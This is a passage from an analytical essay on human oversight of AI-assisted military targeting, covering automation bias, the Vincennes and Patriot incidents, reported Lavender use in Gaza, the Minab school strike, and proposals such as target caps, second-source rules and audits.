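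These studies barely test the effects of fatigue. Skitka's eight flights lasted a little over an hour in total, Holbrook's participants made twelve decisions, and the median cadet finished the whole survey in twelve minutes. An officer who reviewed 1,000 recommendations at 30 seconds each would work about forty times as long as that cadet.

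## What the record of use in war shows

War involves an enemy, commanders in a hurry and the knowledge that a mistake would kill real people, none of which an experiment could reproduce. But the evidence from war is much less orderly. Nobody plants known errors or keeps a control group, and armies decide how much of the record outsiders see.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. Seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the plane, killing all 290 people on board. The formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), could compare the crew's memories with the data the ship's Aegis system had recorded.

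Aegis had tracked the aircraft correctly, and the aircraft's transponder was sending a civilian code. But an operator reported a code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought the operator's equipment might still have been set to the area around the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Other crew members then called out that the plane was descending towards the ship, although the recorded data showed it climbing steadily. Fogarty concluded that stress and an expectation of attack had probably led them to distort what they read.

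The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and forty seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire, while also directing the gun battle. The large screens in front of him did not show altitude, so he depended on people reading it from smaller displays. One officer called out that the plane might be a commercial flight, and Rogers acknowledged this. He gave the order to fire after nobody on the plane answered the ship's radio warnings.

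Kahn and colleagues say Aegis correctly identified the plane as civilian, which slightly overstates what the system did. Aegis measured the plane's position and movement, and the crew had to work out what it was. The crew had labelled it "assumed enemy" under standard procedure because it came from an Iranian airfield. The captain of a nearby frigate, the *Sides*, tracked the same plane and judged it no threat.

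The shared data network may have contributed to the confusion. In a 1992 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, Kristen Dotterway drew attention to a change in the airliner's track number. The network had reassigned the old number to a distant American aircraft that was descending, so anyone who asked about that number would have received accurate information about the American aircraft instead of the airliner.

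The case shows that a crew with good data can still cause a disaster, but it does not show that Aegis in automatic mode would not have fired on the airliner. The system would have applied doctrine settings chosen by the same officers, and those settings might have allowed it to fire on an unidentified aircraft that approached from Iran and ignored warnings.

The recorded data establish the machine's part in this case unusually well. Other parts of the official account were less reliable. The Pentagon had said the *Vincennes* was in international waters, but in 1992 Admiral William Crowe, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the time of the attack, conceded on television that the ship had been in Iranian waters. The navy disciplined nobody, and Rogers later received a medal for his time in command. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million.

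### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both people aboard. According to the summary of the board of inquiry that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2004, the Patriot system had misclassified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew therefore believed that they were the target, and did not correct the error.

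The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They saw a symbol for an incoming missile, and when they interrogated the aircraft electronically, it did not identify itself as friendly, probably because its equipment had failed. They had no direct link to their battalion headquarters, since some of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. They fired in what they took to be self-defence.

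The board found that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because the designers had based them on missiles from all over the world rather than on those Iraq had. The crew's training had also focused on generic threats, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed if the crew had waited. But the symbol gave them little reason to wait, and waiting would have meant risking their lives on a suspicion that the computer was wrong.

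On 2 April a Patriot battery destroyed an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had generated a false track of a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* that an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, the officer's order led directly to the attack, although the officer had not decided to attack.

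In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its review. The board found that Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, even a tiny rate of false classification could produce more false alarms than real attacks. Real targets were also rare in the earlier example of the province with only five launchers, which is why a high score was misleading there.

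The board wanted operators to have more control, with better displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, doubted that a larger human role would be enough by itself. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) argues that people are poorly suited to watching an automatic system for hours and then taking over within seconds. British and American reviewers examined the system separately, so the classification errors are well established, but the public summaries contain less about what each operator was thinking. The British board listed contributory factors, such as the broad criteria and the missing communications, and did not single out one person to blame.

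### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The Patriot crews had to decide about an aircraft that seemed to be attacking them, while Israeli intelligence officers in Gaza mostly had to judge people and buildings that posed no immediate threat to the officers. Yuval Abraham reported on the officers' work for the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call, covering a system called the Gospel in November 2023 and another called Lavender in April 2024. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to Abraham's sources, scores people from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

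His account of Lavender relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that in the first weeks Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, though the number changed with the threshold for marking someone. The army checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified. The sources said it then allowed officers to use the lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. Those wrongly marked included police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or had his old phone.

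One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". This check would catch a woman who had been given a militant's phone, but not a policeman mistaken for a militant. If one in ten of the 37,000 names was wrong, the lists contained about 3,700 mistaken names, and nearly all the men among them would have passed the check. The army did not attack everyone on the lists, so this is not an estimate of wrongful killings.

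Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, which 50 officers could complete in a little over 15 eight-hour shifts. The captain of the *Vincennes* could not have gained time by assigning more officers. If the sources are right, the shortage of time in Gaza came largely from the pace commanders wanted. One source described superiors shouting for more targets.

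The sources also said that in the first weeks the army had allowed officers to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 in an attack on a senior commander. The army often attacked the men at night, when they were at home with their families. Correct identification would not have protected the relatives, so much of the harm the sources described did not depend on Lavender's errors.

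In a statement to *The Guardian*, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the main claims. They said they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom the army may attack. They said their procedure requires an analyst to examine each target independently and check that it meets the legal definition, and requires officers to assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike. They rejected the claim that they had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

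Part of this denial is hard to accept. In a talk at Tel Aviv University in February 2023, reported by *The Guardian* and others, an officer who ran AI work in Israel's signals intelligence unit described software that learned from known militants and ranked other people by their similarity to them. He added that people made the decisions. His talk is evidence that a predictive tool existed, but it doesn't show how carefully officers checked its output after October 2023. The written procedure and the 20-second check could both be real, since an army can require checks that its staff have no time to do.

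In its public description of the Gospel, the army said that one goal was a complete match between the machine's recommendation and the identification made by a person. A match is reassuring if the two reach it independently, but officers who defer to the program will produce the same match. Davidovic has the same worry about displays that developers tune until operators agree.

Later reporting supported parts of Abraham's account. In December 2024 *The New York Times*, drawing on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. It also reported that the army had adopted AI on a vast scale to find new targets, and had often estimated the number of civilians in a building with a crude statistical model instead of watching the building. The IDF acknowledged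 that its rules had changed but maintained that it had followed the law.

The high limit on civilian deaths is therefore well supported. The 10 per cent error rate and the 20-second reviews still depend mainly on Abraham's sources, and it is unclear how typical such short reviews were. Israel has not publicly punished anyone for a strike based on a Lavender recommendation. It dismissed two officers after drone strikes killed seven World Central Kitchen aid workers in April 2024, but it attributed those strikes to misidentification and breaches of procedure, not to Lavender.

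### AI-supported targeting in the Iran war

The Pentagon has been much more open about using AI to find targets in its war with Iran, and its digital chief has credited the Maven Smart System with helping to strike thousands of them. Israel used similar technology. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that American forces had hit 5,500 targets, while an Israeli official counted more than 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets.

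*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of how staff used Maven. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and assess how they fitted an operation's aims. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven cut much of this work to several minutes.

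A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. That is the pace of attack, not the time spent reviewing each target, because staff had prepared targets beforehand. Like Maven's other figures, these measure output rather than accuracy, and at least one approved target was wrong.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

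The Pentagon has not published its investigation. The public knows about it from officials who described it to reporters, nearly always anonymously. In March several news organisations reported a preliminary finding that the United States was responsible for the strike. The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* quotes *The New York Times*'s explanation that US Central Command had used outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

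The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. By 2016 satellite images showed a fence and a separate entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, which summarised reporting by CNN. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility seven years later.

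The Associated Press found that the school had a website and that online maps labelled it. An automatic check against public maps, of the kind targeting experts hope for, might have caught the error. A person searching online for a few minutes might also have caught it.

The officers who approved the targets apparently did receive a more general warning. CNN's sources said the targeting system carried alerts that intelligence on some Iranian sites was years old and needed review. Staff needed a senior officer's approval to put such a site on the strike list, according to a Greek summary of the CNN report, Sofokleous10's *CNN* (2026). Senior commanders gave it, and two of the sources said they did so for "expediency". Analysts had updated the records of mobile and more threatening targets first, so fixed sites like this one remained largely unchecked, according to Aydogan's *US officers ignored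 intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (2026).

While CNN reported on the alerts, Bloomberg's sources described a different problem. They said some Central Command personnel had relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir said it wasn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the company had since built a function that re-reviews intelligence and flags inconsistencies.

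The two accounts are compatible. Commanders may have overridden alerts in one system while staff further along took the absence of an alert in Maven as a good sign, which would be the same error of omission that students made in Skitka's experiment. But nobody has published the evidence needed to confirm this.

It is therefore not established whether AI helped to cause the strike. Bloomberg reported that staff entered the site into Maven with the wrong classification, and that it "ultimately emerged" as a recommended target for the first day. That wording leaves open whether an algorithm ranked the school or officers chose it while using Maven to build their list. Nothing in these accounts suggests that AI misidentified the building, because the false label was already in the database. An earlier Just Security analysis noted that investigators were considering whether an AI-assisted system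 was the source of the error, but that officials thought this unlikely. The later reports of over-reliance concern what people expected from the software and do not contradict the officials' view.

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account also describes a human process and does not suggest that the software ordered the attack. If he is right, the school in Minab was destroyed even though a human was in the loop, as promised.

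The public still does not know what the person who gave final approval saw, or how long that person had. Officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault had left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon had also cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and it is unclear whether one would have revealed the school.

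A photo caption in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* described two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. If that interval is right, someone watching the site might have been able to stop the second missile. The duty of precautions, which Human Rights Watch (2026) invoked in its comments on Minab, would have required them to do so. No public account shows whether anyone was watching.

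In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime and concluded that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding but could support later cases in international courts. The finding concerns the conduct of the United States and does not settle which officer was to blame.

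The Pentagon's own process has been slow. An outside general submitted an initial report in April, and Central Command kept it. Zachary Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that by early July the Pentagon had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. An American official replied that the investigation was meant to replace that review and the delay was necessary because the failures went back years. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that officials intended to withhold the findings until after the elections at the earliest. News coverage since the vote has not reported their release.

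### Which condition failed

The table compares the cases on information, understanding, time and freedom to refuse, using the disputed account of *+972*'s sources for Lavender.

| Case | What the system supplied | Time for the decision | What the person lacked | Publicly known punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vincennes* | Correct track data | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | Accurate information from the crew, and time | None |
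| Patriot and the Tornado | A false missile classification | About a minute | Independent information, understanding of the broad criteria, and time | None |
| Lavender | A name and a score, with about 10% wrong | About 20 seconds | Information and time, with pressure to approve | None |
| Minab | A site with an outdated military label; AI's role not established | Unknown | Correct information; the rest is unclear | None |

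In every case the decision relied on wrong information, but more data would not always have helped. The crew of the *Vincennes* had the correct altitude on their consoles. In Minab an analyst had noticed the change years earlier, but the note never reached the people who needed it. A second source can prevent a mistaken strike only if it reaches the person who approves the strike in a form they can use at the time.

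Freedom to refuse is harder to assess. Rogers could have held fire, and so could the Patriot crew, although both believed they were in danger. The senior commanders in the Iran war had more freedom than almost anyone else in the process, and according to CNN they used it to override a safeguard. Protecting junior officers who refuse a strike would not have addressed the override.

The cases also fit poorly with Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone, because operators mostly escaped public blame, as did nearly everyone above them. The lack of blame may be fair for a Patriot crew that had one minute to respond to a false warning, but it is harder to defend for commanders who set the pace themselves or approved targets despite an alert that the intelligence was old.

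These cases don't show how often officers catch a machine's mistakes. They are known because people died, and reporters have nothing to find when an officer looks at a second image and refuses a bad target. A targeting cell's logs could show how many recommendations its officers refused, how long they looked at each one and which images they opened. Comparing those logs with later evidence about the targets would give rough values for *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that officers refuse, and *f*, the share of right recommendations that they refuse. The Pentagon and the IDF have not published such logs. The data that cleared Aegis became public because the navy released its investigation within weeks. Without those data, people might still accept the crew's sincere memory of a descending aircraft.

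## Where human control can be placed other than at final approval

The school in Minab had been labeled as military for years before anyone approved the strike on it. Patriot's designers had set overly broad criteria for identifying missiles long before a crew had one minute to react to the resulting identification. In both cases, people earlier in the process could have corrected the error far more easily than the person who gave the final order.

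### Replacing the language of the loop

US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues in *The End of the Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" draws attention away from these earlier decisions. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to drop the phrase and judge AI in targeting by whether there is meaningful human control at several stages of a system's development and use.

DiNapoli complains, as the Providence essay on the AMRAAM missile did, that a person's position depends on where one draws the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" also sets no standard for what the person does, so an inattentive operator still counts. He cites three law professors who found nine roles for a human in the loop, from correcting errors to being a "warm body" whose job policymakers want to save. His most basic objection is that the phrase defines people by their position relative to a machine, when the machine should be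 subordinate to them.

DiNapoli's example of a neglected earlier decision is the design of the controls on the destroyer *John S. McCain*, which turned into the path of a tanker in the Singapore Strait in August 2017. Ten sailors died in the collision. The navy's first report blamed the crew for complacency and poor procedure, and the navy later charged the captain and a chief petty officer. But the National Transportation Safety Board found that the design of the ship's new touch-screen controls had made errors more likely. In the mode the crew was using, a sailor at one station could take over the steering from another station without the agreement of the sailor there, and the crew lost track of which station had control. According to a press investigation that DiNapoli quotes, nobody responsible for developing or installing the controls had faced known consequences.

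DiNapoli is right about the loop, but his replacement, "meaningful human control", is vague too. Boardman and McNeish, in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, report that several states at the Geneva talks consider the term too ambiguous for law. DiNapoli thinks the Pentagon already applies the standard in effect, though in a disjointed form. Changing the phrase will achieve little unless somebody specifies what each person must be able to do.

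A NATO research group worked for several years on *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems*, which NATO STO published in December 2025. The report distinguishes control in real time from control beforehand, control by one person from control by several, and direct from indirect control. According to Nordic Defence Sector, the group identified 17 methods, which range from design guidelines to measures of situational awareness and training for whole organisations. Its "holistic bowtie model" relates methods that work on the individual to those that work on the system, the organisation and society. The group stresses that no single solution fits every system. This is sensible, but an army that can afford only some of the methods would still have to decide which to use.

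### Eight points of control

The table lists the main points at which people can shape an attack, roughly in order. In practice armies go back and forth between them.

| Point of control | Who acts | What they can change | Good it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | Ministers and senior commanders | Whether to use AI for a task at all | Dignity, lawful judgement |
| Training data and thresholds | Developers, and the officers who instruct them | What the program recognises, and how strong a match it needs | Fewer mistakes |
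| Tests | Testers and trained operators | The display, the training, and whether the system enters service | Fewer mistakes |
| Legal review | Government lawyers | Whether forces may use the system, and on what conditions | Lawful judgement |
| Limits of use | Designers and commanders | Target types, area and duration | Lawful judgement, fewer mistakes |
| Rules for an operation | The commander and legal advisers | Who may approve what, how fast, and at what risk to civilians | Lawful judgement |
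| Logs and audit | Staff outside the targeting cell | Settings, pace, and whether use continues | Fewer mistakes, fair responsibility |
| Investigation | Military and outside investigators | Punishment, compensation and redesign | Fair responsibility |

**Choice of tasks.** The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026) recommends deciding early which uses AI is unsuitable for. A ministry might let a program sort satellite images but forbid it to score people, so that no officer is given a ranked list of them. The ministry would have to decide again whenever the program gained a new function. A decision about Project Maven's original work on drone footage would not have covered the strike options that its successor now generates.

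**Training data and thresholds.** How to trade missed launchers against mistaken nominations is a moral and legal choice, so an officer with the authority to make it should set the threshold, using error rates that the developers supply. The AutoPractices Project also wants developers to document the limits and biases of their training data, and to make sure people read the documents. Control at this point fails if the data come from somewhere unlike the battlefield, or if a staff officer quietly changes the threshold later.

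Human control can be built into the tests a system has to pass. Boardman and McNeish, who work at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, describe six dimensions of control from the NATO research. Four roughly match the ICRC's conditions for effective control, and the other two are the ability to change what the system does and the ability to predict its behaviour. The NATO group turned each dimension into sample requirements that testers could check. One requires a system to give a trained person "[sufficient time]" to understand the situation, decide and act. The brackets mark a figure that each project has to fill in, so whoever sets the figure decides how strict the requirement is. A project under pressure could write "20 seconds" and pass its own test. Tests also mislead when the operators are rested and no superior is demanding more targets.

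**Legal review.** Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. Lawyers can reject a weapon or attach conditions, such as a ban on using it in towns. However, they depend on test results, and they review a type of weapon rather than a particular attack. The weapon may also change after the review. Boardman and McNeish recommend rapid new tests whenever someone retrains or adapts a system, and lawyers would then need to repeat any review that relied on the old results. Software that only recommends targets might not be reviewed at all.

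**Limits of use.** Jonathan Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) treats "context control" as one of five parts of human control. For an autonomous weapon, this means restricting where, when and against what it operates. Similar limits would work for decision-support software. For example, a program could nominate vehicles but not buildings, and a nomination could lapse if the newest image of the site was more than 30 days old. The 30-day rule would have removed the school in Minab from the list until somebody looked at it again. But senior commanders reportedly overrode the warnings they did have, and a limit that commanders can waive to save time won't reliably protect people when commanders are in a hurry.

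A commander can set rules before an operation, such as requiring a higher rank to approve strikes near hospitals or guaranteeing that nobody will punish an officer for a reasonable refusal. These rules apply to every strike in the operation, so bad ones do great damage. Israel's October 2023 order on civilian deaths was also a form of advance control.

**Logs, audit and investigation.** The AutoPractices Project calls for logs like the "black boxes" of civil aviation. A useful log would record which images the officer opened, who had changed the settings, and the final approval. Auditors could then check decisions against later evidence while the operation continued. They may find it hard to say that the operation's pace is too fast if they report to the commander responsible for it. Investigators work more slowly and usually start after a disaster, but they can trace an error back to a developer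 or a minister. They cannot do this if the inquiry looks only at the crew, as the first inquiry did in the *McCain* case.

### Santoro's white van

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, would place the main human control in the design of the system. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, he imagines that intelligence has linked a threat to a white van. Soldiers who see one must judge from its movements, timing and surroundings whether it carries explosives. Against the usual view that only a person on the spot can read such cues, Santoro argues that developers can build them into a model if they are regular enough to guide a person. If they are not, he says, the person is relying on intuition, which stress and fatigue distort.

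Critics say combat is too varied for any model. Santoro replies that if a situation is too new for a model trained on extensive data, a hurried operator would hardly do better. He concludes that those in authority should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against civilian harm, in line with doctrine and law. Operators would monitor the whole system instead of vetoing individual targets, looking for signs of failure such as a pattern of attacks that drifted from what its designers expected.

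His argument is strongest for an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". The experiments on automation bias support him there, because people who have nothing to check a machine against tend to accept its output. He says much less about an operator who has more information, for instance from a patrol that has just watched children climb into the van. His reply about new situations also leaves out the option of waiting. A soldier who cannot make sense of a scene can hold fire, while a model may still give it a confident score. Designers could program a delay for unfamiliar scenes, but only if the model can detect them.

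The job he leaves to operators is also harder than it sounds. Patriot's history suggests that people are poor at watching an automatic system for hours and then stepping in. Operators can also see a drift in the number or location of attacks much sooner than a drift in how many targets were wrong, which may take weeks to establish.

### A commander's intent as a set of weights

In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University argue that by the time an officer sees a proposed strike, algorithms may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the officer few real options. But requiring approval for each of those earlier steps would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive. They propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and weights that guide all of the software's decisions,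 including the early ones.

They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum, *A*(*f*), in which the frequency *f* stands for how quickly a kind of behaviour changes. Low frequencies represent lasting matters such as the commander's aims and policy limits, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. A weighting function, *W*(*f*), strengthens or weakens each part according to the mission, the acceptable risk and the conditions. The result, *S*(*f*), is what the system actually does. The natural reading is a simple product:

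*S*(*f*) = *W*(*f*) × *A*(*f*).

Suppose a swarm of drones diverts towards ten newly detected vehicles an hour when quick diversions have a weight of 1. Near a town, the commander might lower the weight to 0.2, which would reduce the diversions to two an hour. Over open water, the commander could leave it at 1.

This addresses a weakness of final approval, because the commander's choices would affect the options before anyone saw them. But weights are unsuitable for some rules. The law bans attacks on clinics, and a weight would only make them less frequent, so the ban has to be a fixed constraint that no context can relax. Annett and Giordano include constraints as well as weights, but they are also developing the scheme with fuzzy logic, in which control is a matter of degree, so they would need to specify which rules are exempt from that logic.

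Frequency is also a poor guide to moral importance. Breaking off an attack because a man has raised his hands is a quick reaction to a local event, so a setting that damps quick reactions to keep the swarm on its mission could damp that one too. The article contains no test results and no explanation of how a staff would turn an order such as "spare the bridge if you can" into numbers.

### When nobody judges the particular attack

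Both proposals face the objection that a setting chosen in advance, like the area that Davidovic's officer marks, cannot take account of someone who surrenders months later. Unless someone looks at the individual attack, nobody judges whether it is proportionate. Control in advance also divides responsibility among ministers, engineers, testers, lawyers and commanders, who can each blame the others. *Losing the Loop*, a companion article on the same model from Annett and Giordano's institute, INSS, warns that "passive oversight and diffuse responsibility create the most dangerous conditions".

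Santoro replies that everyone in the chain is accountable, but for different things. Armed forces already distinguish between mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and they can apply the same scale to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who followed the established procedures in good faith is in a different position from one who ignored a known fault.

That is fair in principle, but in the *McCain* case the crew were charged even though the controls were also at fault. An engineer is also unlikely to know about any particular strike, so criminal guilt is hard to prove. A practical remedy would be for one commander to sign for the thresholds, limits and pace before each operation, after seeing the measured error rates. This would help satisfy the tracing condition for meaningful human control.

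Supporters of early control can reply that the missing judgement is often missing already, because an officer with 20 seconds to approve an attack does not weigh the harm to the neighbours either. Early limits can also confine weapons to places such as the open sea, where the objection matters least. In a town, the reply shows only that hurried approval is bad, and somebody still needs to notice the man who surrenders. Early control is best used there to shorten the list of attacks, so that a person has time to judge each one that remains.

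### Shortages of time that commanders create

In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) keep the person at the point of decision and ask what that person needs. The ICRC's standard for autonomous weapons calls for limits on the duration, scope and scale of use, and they extend it to decision-support systems. Under the extended standard, the people who decide must be able to check whether the system's reports are true, judge its advice carefully, foresee the effects of acting on it, and filter out what is wrong.

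Amoroso and colleagues separate two kinds of time pressure. One is inherent, as with a nuclear missile, which typically arrives less than 30 minutes after launch. Some specialists hope that AI could detect launches sooner and give leaders longer to think. Amoroso and colleagues answer that even a very accurate system might occasionally report an attack that isn't happening. Staff would have to check every alarm, which could use up the time the AI had saved.

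Commanders also create time pressure. The chapter relies on *+972*'s disputed reporting from Gaza, in which an intelligence source said that superiors judged officers by how many targets they produced. Incentives can also discourage officers from overriding the program, because an officer who wrongly overrides it takes the blame personally, while one who follows it can blame the AI.

Amoroso and colleagues propose that designers build displays that slow people down at the most serious decisions without overloading them, that armies state who is responsible for what at each stage from design to use, and that training teach officers to question the software as well as operate it. They would prefer a treaty to require these measures, with national military manuals as the second-best option. The measures are reasonable, but better training has only partly reduced automation bias in experiments,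 and a clear display does not help an officer whose superior wants the target list finished by evening. None of the measures limits the number of targets, although the ICRC's limit on scale suggests doing so.

### Two hundred targets in a day

Suppose a commander must approve or refuse 200 recommended targets in a day. That number is plausible, since sources quoted by Amoroso and colleagues said that Israel's output in Gaza rose from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. One source reported spending 20 seconds per target, and at that rate the commander would finish in about 67 minutes. Suppose this commander is more careful and works for ten hours, which allows three minutes per target.

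Suppose 20 of the 200 targets are wrong. The commander sees only the images that the program used, and refuses 6 of the wrong targets and 9 of the 180 right ones. Headquarters then tries two safeguards. It caps each commander at 60 targets a day, and it requires staff to support every target with a second source, from a different sensor or a person on the ground, before the commander sees it. In the table, the 60 targets under the cap contain the same share of errors as the full list, and longer review raises the share of errors caught from 30 to 50 per cent. The second-source rule removes about two-thirds of the wrong targets and one-sixth of the right ones from the list. All these rates are invented.

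| Arrangement | Targets the commander sees | Minutes for each | Wrong targets approved | Right targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 200 | 3 | 14 | 171 | 7.6% |
| Cap of 60 | 60 | 10 | 3 | 51 | 5.6% |
| Second source | 157 | Nearly 4 | 5 | 143 | 3.4% |
| Both | 47 | Nearly 13 | 1 | 43 | 2.3% |

The cap reduces the wrong approvals from 14 to 3, but mainly because the army attacks less. If the commander had spent only three minutes on each of the 60 targets, he would still have approved about 4 wrong ones. The cap also leaves 126 right targets waiting, and some of those launchers may fire. An army that cannot accept this could appoint more commanders. Reviewing 200 targets at ten minutes each takes about 33 hours, which four commanders could cover in a ten-hour day. A cap suits an offensive whose pace the army chooses, but under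 missile attack the army cannot choose its pace, and headquarters would have to lift the cap. Headquarters must also make sure that commanders do not treat the maximum of 60 as a quota.

Requiring a second source lowers the share of errors further and still permits nearly three times as many correct strikes as the cap. At 15 minutes for each of 200 targets, the search takes 50 hours of staff time, or ten hours for five analysts. The second source also has to be independent of the first. Two databases would have confirmed the school in Minab as a military site if one had copied the same old label from the other.

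Without safeguards, the commander's approval means that nothing looked obviously wrong in three minutes. Under the second-source rule, a target without separate evidence is refused by default, so the staff have to justify keeping it on the list, and the commander no longer has to explain to a superior why a doubtful target was removed. With nearly 13 minutes, the commander can also ask who lives next to a correctly identified launcher and whether the strike can wait, which the table does not measure.

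A sample audit can improve decisions on later days. Each evening, people outside the commander's staff draw 20 approved targets at random and re-examine them using all available evidence, including images taken after the strikes. If the commander has no other safeguard, a day's sample will contain no wrong target about one time in five, so one clean sample is weak evidence that the approvals are sound. Over a week, the auditors would examine 140 targets and could expect to find about 11 wrong ones, provided the strikes had not destroyed the evidence. They should also sample refused targets to estimate how many sound recommendations the commander turns down.

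If the auditors finish after the strike, the audit comes too late for the people attacked. Either way, it gives the commander a measured error rate and a reason to raise the threshold, lower the cap or suspend the program. A commander who keeps approving targets in the same way after learning that about one in 13 is wrong has knowingly accepted that risk and can fairly be asked to answer for it.
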